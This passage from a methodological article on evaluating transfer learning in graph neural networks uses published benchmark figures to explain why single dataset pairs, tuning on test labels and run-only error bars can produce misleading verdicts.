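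These figures probably overstate careless tuning somewhat. The best of many published scores is partly luck, and the analysis does not correct for its many comparisons. It also matches methods by name, although one paper's "GCN" may have components that another's lacks. The leaderboard leaves out few-shot and out-of-distribution results, so it does not measure how often transfer studies have this problem. But those studies often use the same baselines, and there is usually no public record of good scores to check those baselines against.

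### Text-only controls and memorised data

When nodes come with text, a text-only control helps separate the language model's contribution from the graph's. It uses the same language model, class descriptions and target labels as the full model but ignores the links. A researcher can run both the control and the full model with and without source training.

Suppose the text-only model scores 55% without source training and 62% with it, and the full model scores 60% and 64%. Source training adds seven points without links and four with them, so it has mostly taught the model to match texts to classes. After that training, the links add only two points. A paper that reported only the 64% could easily present it as transfer of graph knowledge.

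The comparison should also account for class descriptions. Yu and colleagues attribute the strong results of G2P2 and GraphCLIP on some targets to the models' use of label text. A description of what counts as fraud, for example, gives a model information about the target, so a baseline without it is at a disadvantage.

A text-only control is less useful if the language model has memorised test data. The text-only and full models were trained on the same pages, so comparing them removes part of the advantage from memorisation. But if the language model has memorised most of the labels, both will score highly and a real transfer gain may be too small to detect.

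A safer test would use papers that appeared after the language model's training data ends, or a social network whose profiles and labels have never been public. Researchers could also avoid language models, as Sato did with Acacia's simple word counts. The score would be lower, but it would be clearer where it came from.

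## Why can one pair of datasets give the wrong verdict?

A model can do well on one target graph and badly on another, and a test on a single pair of datasets doesn't show how much the result would change with a different pair. Any two datasets also differ in several ways, such as features, labels and size, so a score may depend little on the change of domain.

### One model on three targets

In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, SAMGPT trained on citation data beats a GCN trained from scratch by 11 points on one of the social and web graphs but does not beat it on another. Both models have one labelled target node per class.

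| Target | Classes | Accuracy, GCN → SAMGPT | Macro-F1, GCN → SAMGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2 | 48.0 → 59.2 | 28.7 → 36.3 |
| Actor | 5 | 26.5 → 25.8 | 20.2 → 19.7 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 48.6 → 48.1 | 43.4 → 46.2 |

A paper that tested only on Wikipedia could report clear transfer from citation networks to a social graph, while one that tested only on Actor would report none. On Pubmed, which is itself a citation network, SAMGPT's accuracy is no better than the GCN's, so a paper that tested only on Wikipedia and Pubmed could even conclude that far transfer is easier than near transfer.

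The Wikipedia gain is less impressive given that the task has only two classes. Random guessing would score 50%, so the GCN's 48% is about what a model would get if it had learned nothing. If bans are rare, tossing a coin for each user gives an F1 of about 67 for users who are not banned and close to 0 for users who are, which average to a macro-F1 of about 33. The GCN scores slightly below that and SAMGPT slightly above it.

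On Pubmed, the verdict depends on the measure. SAMGPT loses half a point of accuracy but gains 2.8 points of macro-F1, because its correct predictions are spread more evenly across the three classes. On Actor, it is slightly behind on both measures.

The ranking of pre-trained models changes too. G2P2 trails SAMGPT by 15 points on Wikipedia, 44.3% to 59.2%, but leads it by three on Actor, 28.9% to 25.8%. The rankings are the same in macro-F1. They probably differ between the datasets because G2P2 relies on text, which Actor's nodes have and Wikipedia's lack. G2P2's lead on Actor also depends on the number of labels. With five per class, SAMGPT is ahead in accuracy and G2P2 is ahead only in macro-F1.

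### How certain is the gain on Wikipedia?

The scores on Wikipedia vary enormously between runs, with a standard deviation of 30.30 points for SAMGPT and 39.11 for the GCN. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the gap between the averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{30.30^2 + 39.11^2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of independent runs per model. There are 250 runs, made up of 50 draws of labelled nodes (episodes) with five random seeds each. With *n* = 250, the standard error is 3.1 points and the gap of 11.2 points is 3.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference. With *n* = 50, the standard error is 7.0 points and the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two.

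The right number lies in between, because the five runs in an episode share the same labelled nodes and so are not fully independent. They would count as one run if the seed made no difference, and as five if the choice of nodes made no difference. With only one labelled node per class, the choice of nodes probably matters more than the seed, which favours the cautious calculation.

The formula also treats the comparison as unpaired, as if SAMGPT and the GCN had received different labelled nodes. If both models used the same 50 episodes, an unusually bad draw would probably lower both scores, so the gap would vary less than the formula implies. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, for example, the cautious standard error falls from 7.0 to 5.0 and the gap becomes 2.2 standard errors. Yu and colleagues publish averages and standard deviations, which are not enough to calculate the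 correlation.

On Actor and Pubmed, the accuracy gaps are less than half a standard error by the cautious calculation. They therefore show only that any benefit from pre-training was too small to detect, not that pre-training did harm.

### Why more runs do not replace more graphs

With 5,000 episodes instead of 50, the standard error on Wikipedia would fall to 0.7 points. That would show whether SAMGPT beats the GCN on this graph, but it wouldn't make the result on Actor any easier to predict. For a claim about social networks in general, the target graph is a sample of one from a large population.

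Suppose a researcher tests on *J* targets with *R* independent runs on each. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true gain from one target to another, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single measured gain around the true gain for its target. If the targets are a random sample, the standard error of the average gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2}{JR}}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. With $\tau$ = 5 and $\sigma$ = 20, the result is:

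| Targets | Runs per target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.8 |

Fifty runs spread over ten targets are more informative than 5,000 runs on one. With one target, the standard error cannot fall below 5 and the researcher cannot estimate $\tau$, so the published error bars leave out this uncertainty.

In the benchmark, SAMGPT classified nodes on nine targets after pre-training only on citation data. The next table shows its gain on each target over two models without source training, the GCN and the graph attention network (GAT).

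| Target | Accuracy gain over GCN | Accuracy gain over GAT | Macro-F1 gain over GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | −0.5 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| ogbn-mag | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Wikipedia | +11.2 | +13.9 | +7.6 |
| Actor | −0.7 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Chameleon | +1.4 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Products | +3.2 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| T-Finance | +6.7 | −5.0 | +10.3 |
| DGraph | +5.5 | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| ogbn-proteins | +0.1 | +3.7 | +11.9 |

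Replacing the GCN with the GAT changes the sign of the accuracy gain on Pubmed, Actor and T-Finance, but the average gain over all nine targets is 3.1 points with either model. That average is therefore a more stable basis for a verdict than the result on any single target.

SAMGPT's average gain over the GCN is still uncertain. If we treat the nine gains as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below 0 to about 6 points. Wikipedia contributes 40% of the total gain, and without it the average falls to 2.0 points. For the three social and web targets, the average is 3.9 points, but the interval of −12 to 20 is so wide that it gives almost no information. Even these intervals are optimistic, because the targets are not a random sample and SAMGPT is one of the better models of the eight.

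### What else changes with the domain

Cora and Wikipedia, for example, differ in more than topic. Cora has text, seven classes and no timestamps, while Wikipedia has no text, has two classes and changes over time. If a model fails on Wikipedia, any of these differences could be the reason.

| What changes | Example | A comparison that would help isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | papers to film actors | targets with different topics but similar structure |
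| Features | words to a user's activity | the same target with different features |
| Structure | homophily of 0.81 in Cora, 0.56 in Actor | the same target with rewired links |
| Size | 2,708 nodes in Cora, 3.7 million in DGraph | smaller samples from the large graph |
| Label difficulty | a paper's subject, a page's traffic | a model trained on plenty of target labels |
| Direction | citation to social only | the same two graphs with their roles swapped |

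Some of these differences come from the researcher's choices, not from the domains. Yu and colleagues' version of SAMGPT reduces every graph's features to 50 numbers per node, so a poor score may reflect information lost in the compression. They also run the models on small target graphs whole, but use only a sample of each node's neighbourhood for large ones such as Products and DGraph.

The choice of label can change a graph's homophily even when the topic stays the same. Photo and Amazon-HeTGB both link Amazon products that people often buy together. Photo labels products by category and has a homophily of 0.83, while Amazon-HeTGB labels them by average customer rating and has a homophily of 0.38. A model that relies on linked nodes sharing a label could therefore succeed on one and fail on the other, and a researcher who tested it on only one would draw the wrong conclusion about shopping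 graphs.

Measuring transfer gain instead of the raw score removes only part of the effect of label difficulty. On a very easy target, the model without source training may already score 95%, which leaves little room for a gain. On a target whose features carry no information about the label, source training cannot help.

### Swapping source and target

Training on graph A and testing on graph B tells a researcher little about the result of training on B and testing on A. In *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 directed tasks on ten graphs, testing each pair in both directions. The graphs come from four families of networks (citation, airport, blog and Twitch). All graphs within a family have the same features and classes, so the shifts between them are near shifts.

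The table gives the macro-F1 of a GCN that learns only from the labelled source.

| Graphs | First to second | Second to first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACMv9, Citationv1 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 0.2 |
| ACMv9, DBLPv7 | 61.4 | 57.3 | 4.0 |
| Citationv1, DBLPv7 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 1.4 |
| USA, Brazil | 45.1 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| USA, Europe | 34.2 | 30.3 | 3.9 |
| Europe, Brazil | 32.7 | 25.3 | 7.4 |
| Blog1, Blog2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 1.1 |
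| German Twitch, English Twitch | 56.2 | 57.3 | 1.1 |

Swapping the source and target graphs hardly changes the score for ACMv9 and Citationv1, but changes it by almost 16 points for the American and Brazilian airports. A symmetric distance between two graphs cannot explain that difference, since it is the same in both directions.

The two directions differ in both their source and their target, so results from the USA–Brazil pair alone cannot show what causes the gap. The American graph may be the better source because it has 1,190 airports and the Brazilian one has only 131, or the Brazilian airports may be easier to classify.

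The European graph helps separate these explanations. The American source beats the European one by 12 points on the Brazilian target, and it beats the Brazilian one by nine on the European target. This suggests that the American graph is a good source whatever the target. Brazil is also the easier target for both of the other sources. The American source scores 11 points higher on Brazil than on Europe, and the European source scores two points higher on Brazil than on the USA. In a fit with one number per source and one per target, the better source accounts for about ten of the 16 points and the easier target for about four. The fit is rough because it has five free parameters and only six scores, but a single pair of datasets could not separate the two effects at all.

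Swapping the source and target datasets can also reverse the ranking of methods, so testing only one direction can favor the method that does worse in the other. ADAlign learns how to measure and reduce the difference between source and target representations, while DGSDA adapts features and links separately. ADAlign scored 75.6 and DGSDA 63.4 from the USA to Brazil, but ADAlign scored 47.9 and DGSDA 56.2 from Brazil to the USA.

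The dataset family matters even more for the main idea behind EviGDA, Liu and colleagues' own method, which is to combine a GNN with a small network that ignores the links. Adding this network improved macro-F1 by 0.05 points on citation networks, 1.4 on Twitch, 8.2 on airports and 10.6 on blogs. Someone who would think the idea essential after testing only blogs would probably have discarded it after testing only citation networks.

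### A small pool of test graphs

A ranking can change even without a new test graph. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) compared four GNN architectures on many random splits of the same datasets and found that a different split could produce a dramatically different ranking. They also found that simpler architectures could beat more elaborate ones when all were tuned equally carefully.

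A new split changes which nodes the model learns from and which it classifies, but the graph, features and classes remain the same. Since a new target changes all of these, rankings are likely to be at least as unstable across targets as across splits.

Averaging over many splits reduces the effect of chance in how the data are split, but the verdict still depends on the choice of dataset. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that this choice is too narrow, with researchers relying too much on academic citation networks and two-dimensional molecular graphs, often with inconsistent splits. Some datasets are also very small. MUTAG has 188 molecules, so a test set with a tenth of them has only 19, and one changed prediction moves accuracy by about five percentage points.

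In their position paper, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report a transfer experiment with mixed results. They pre-trained a message-passing network and a graph transformer on small molecules, images converted into graphs, and graphs of function calls in programs. They then froze the core of each model and tested it on three other datasets with new input and output layers, varying the number of training steps.

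With few training steps, both models transferred well to another image dataset and to Stargazers, a collection of social networks. On Peptides-struct, which contains large molecules, the transformer gained slightly, but after 3,000 and 10,000 steps the message-passing network did worse than one trained from scratch. The source data included molecules but no social networks, so the closer match in topic gave the weaker result. Anyone who tested only Peptides-struct or only Stargazers would have missed this difference.

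The pool of datasets has grown since then, but unevenly. Yu and colleagues' 2026 benchmark covers many topics, but none of its social and web graphs is a network of friends. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues used the standard set of ten graphs from earlier adaptation studies. Cora has been used to test GraphAny, ZeroG, FLO, Acacia, NodePFN and NeighborDiv, among others. Good results on Cora in six papers are much weaker evidence about citation networks than good results on six different networks would be.

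### Building a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows how transfer gain varies between pairs of datasets. It has one row per source and one column per target, with several graphs at each distance, and each cell holds the gain for that pair. The gains in this small example are invented.

| Source | Citation target 1 | Citation target 2 | Social target 1 | Social target 2 | Social target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
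| Citation A | +8 | +5 | +7 | −3 | −1 |
| Citation B | +6 | +7 | +5 | −4 | 0 |
| Social A | +3 | +1 | +8 | +2 | +5 |
| Social B | +2 | −1 | +9 | +1 | +3 |

A study that trained on Citation A and tested on Social target 1 would report a gain of 7 points, while one that used Citation B and Social target 2 would report a loss of 4. The average gain over all six citation-to-social pairs is 0.7 points, compared with 6.5 points between citation networks.

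Social target 1 benefits from every source, by 5 to 9 points, so its large gain from Citation A is not evidence that citation networks are especially useful for it. On the three social targets, social sources give larger gains than citation sources, by an average of 2.5, 5 and 4.5 points respectively. This advantage varies much less than the gains, which range from −4 to +9.

Real studies already contain parts of such matrices. Yu and colleagues' benchmark compares citation-only pre-training with pre-training on two other collections of graphs. This gives three rows, but each row is a mixture, so the effect of a single source remains unknown. The benchmark also has no row trained only on social networks, so it cannot show whether citation networks are worse sources for social targets than other social networks would be.

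### Changing one thing at a time

Even testing on many pairs of real graphs doesn't separate the effects of some differences, since social networks may differ from citation networks in the same few ways every time. Synthetic shifts can help because the researcher decides what changes.

Liu and colleagues rewired four target graphs in steps, changing which nodes were linked but keeping each node's features and number of links. This lowered homophily but did not change the predictions of the network that ignores links. The table shows the GNN's drop in macro-F1 at the strongest level of rewiring.

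| Source and target | Points lost |
|---|---|
| ACMv9 to Citationv1 | 69.9 |
| Blog1 to Blog2 | 27.1 |
| English Twitch to German Twitch | 10.4 |
| USA to Brazil | 0.8 |

Rewiring removed most of the GNN's score on one target but barely affected it on another. The airport data had the smallest loss, probably because its features encode each airport's number of links, which the rewiring preserved, whereas a citation model also gains a lot from the words in neighbouring papers. A controlled shift is therefore good evidence of how one change affects one pair, but it needs repeating on other pairs before it can support a general claim about structure.

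Synthetic shifts also have to resemble shifts that happen in practice. Random rewiring produces neighbourhoods that real citation networks may never have. A researcher could instead lower homophily to the level of a particular social network and keep the citation features. If the model then fails as badly as it does on the real social network, structure is a plausible cause. If it still does well, the features or labels are more likely to explain its failure on the social network.

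### Choosing the model before the test

A matrix of results is misleading if the researcher tunes the model separately for each cell using the target's test labels. Each cell then contains the best result found in hindsight, which a user without those labels could not have obtained.

The risk of a wrong verdict grows with the number of settings tried. Liu and colleagues tried 96 combinations of training settings on each task, along with four ways to weight the two networks in EviGDA. They also picked the training round with the best macro-F1, and they describe no separate validation data. If the target test labels guided these choices, the published scores are too high. EviGDA ranked first on 15 of the 16 tasks and might still do so in a stricter test, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

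The effect can be large even when all settings are equally good. Suppose 96 settings have the same true score, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest measured score will be about 2.5 points above the true score. For an equally good rival method with only five settings, the gain would be about 1.2 points, so the first method would appear better only because it had more settings.

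A safer procedure is to set aside some graphs as development targets, use them to choose the architecture, training settings and stopping rule, and write those choices down before testing on the remaining targets. If the method needs tuning on each new graph, the tuning rule should use only the few labels a real user would have. GOOD's results on validation data illustrate how this rule can change which method performs best, so the description of the method should include it.

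### Intervals that include the choice of graphs

An error bar from repeated runs reflects variation from the choice of labelled nodes and the random seed, but not from the choice of graphs. To include that variation, the researcher can resample the datasets along with the runs. This is a form of bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data at hand.

Liu and colleagues used a two-level bootstrap. They drew 16 tasks at random from their 16, allowing repeats, and then drew five runs from each chosen task, again allowing repeats. They averaged the results, repeated the process 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. EviGDA beat the better of its two networks by 1.98 points on average, with an interval from 0.67 to 3.67.

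This improves on error bars from runs alone, but the 16 tasks are not independent. ACMv9 appears in four of them, and six use citation networks. The method's gain over the GNN alone depends so strongly on the family that the family is arguably the right unit of analysis. Across the four family averages (0.05, 1.4, 8.2 and 10.6), the mean gain is 5.1 points, with a conventional 95% interval from −3 to 13. Four values are too few for a reliable interval, which is the main limitation of the evidence for graphs outside these families.

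In a transfer matrix, the researcher should resample whole rows and columns, because cells in the same row share a source and cells in the same column share a target. In the invented matrix, the gains on the three social targets, averaged over the two citation sources, are +6, −3.5 and −0.5. Resampling only the targets means drawing three of them with repeats, which gives 27 equally likely draws. The lowest possible average, −3.5, and the highest, +6, each have a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The interval therefore covers the full range, and the matrix is not enough to tell whether training on citation networks helps on social ones.

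The advantage of social sources over citation sources is clearer. It stays between +1 and +6 in every possible resample, even when the sources are also redrawn. Three targets and two sources of each kind are still a small sample, and no resampling method can represent a type of graph missing from the matrix.

### What a single pair can show

One pair of datasets is enough to disprove a universal claim, such as the claim that citation-trained models always match a simple GCN on new graphs. After pre-training on citation networks, MDGFM scored 18.2% on Actor, while a GCN without pre-training scored 26.5%. The gap is more than four standard errors, even if only the 50 episodes count as independent. It does not prove that pre-training caused the lower score, because the two models also differ in design.

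A single pair can also show that transfer is possible. If a model trained only on citation networks clearly beat an identical untrained copy on one social network, with the same target labels and no tuning on the test data, then some knowledge would have transferred. How often this happens would still be unknown.

A single target is also appropriate when the researcher cares about only one. A company that wants to classify users of its own network does not need an average over other networks. It should test on its own network, with as many labels as it expects to have, and repeat the test with different sets of labelled users. In practice it will have only one set, so a spread like the 30 points on Wikipedia could matter more to it than an average gain of 11 points.
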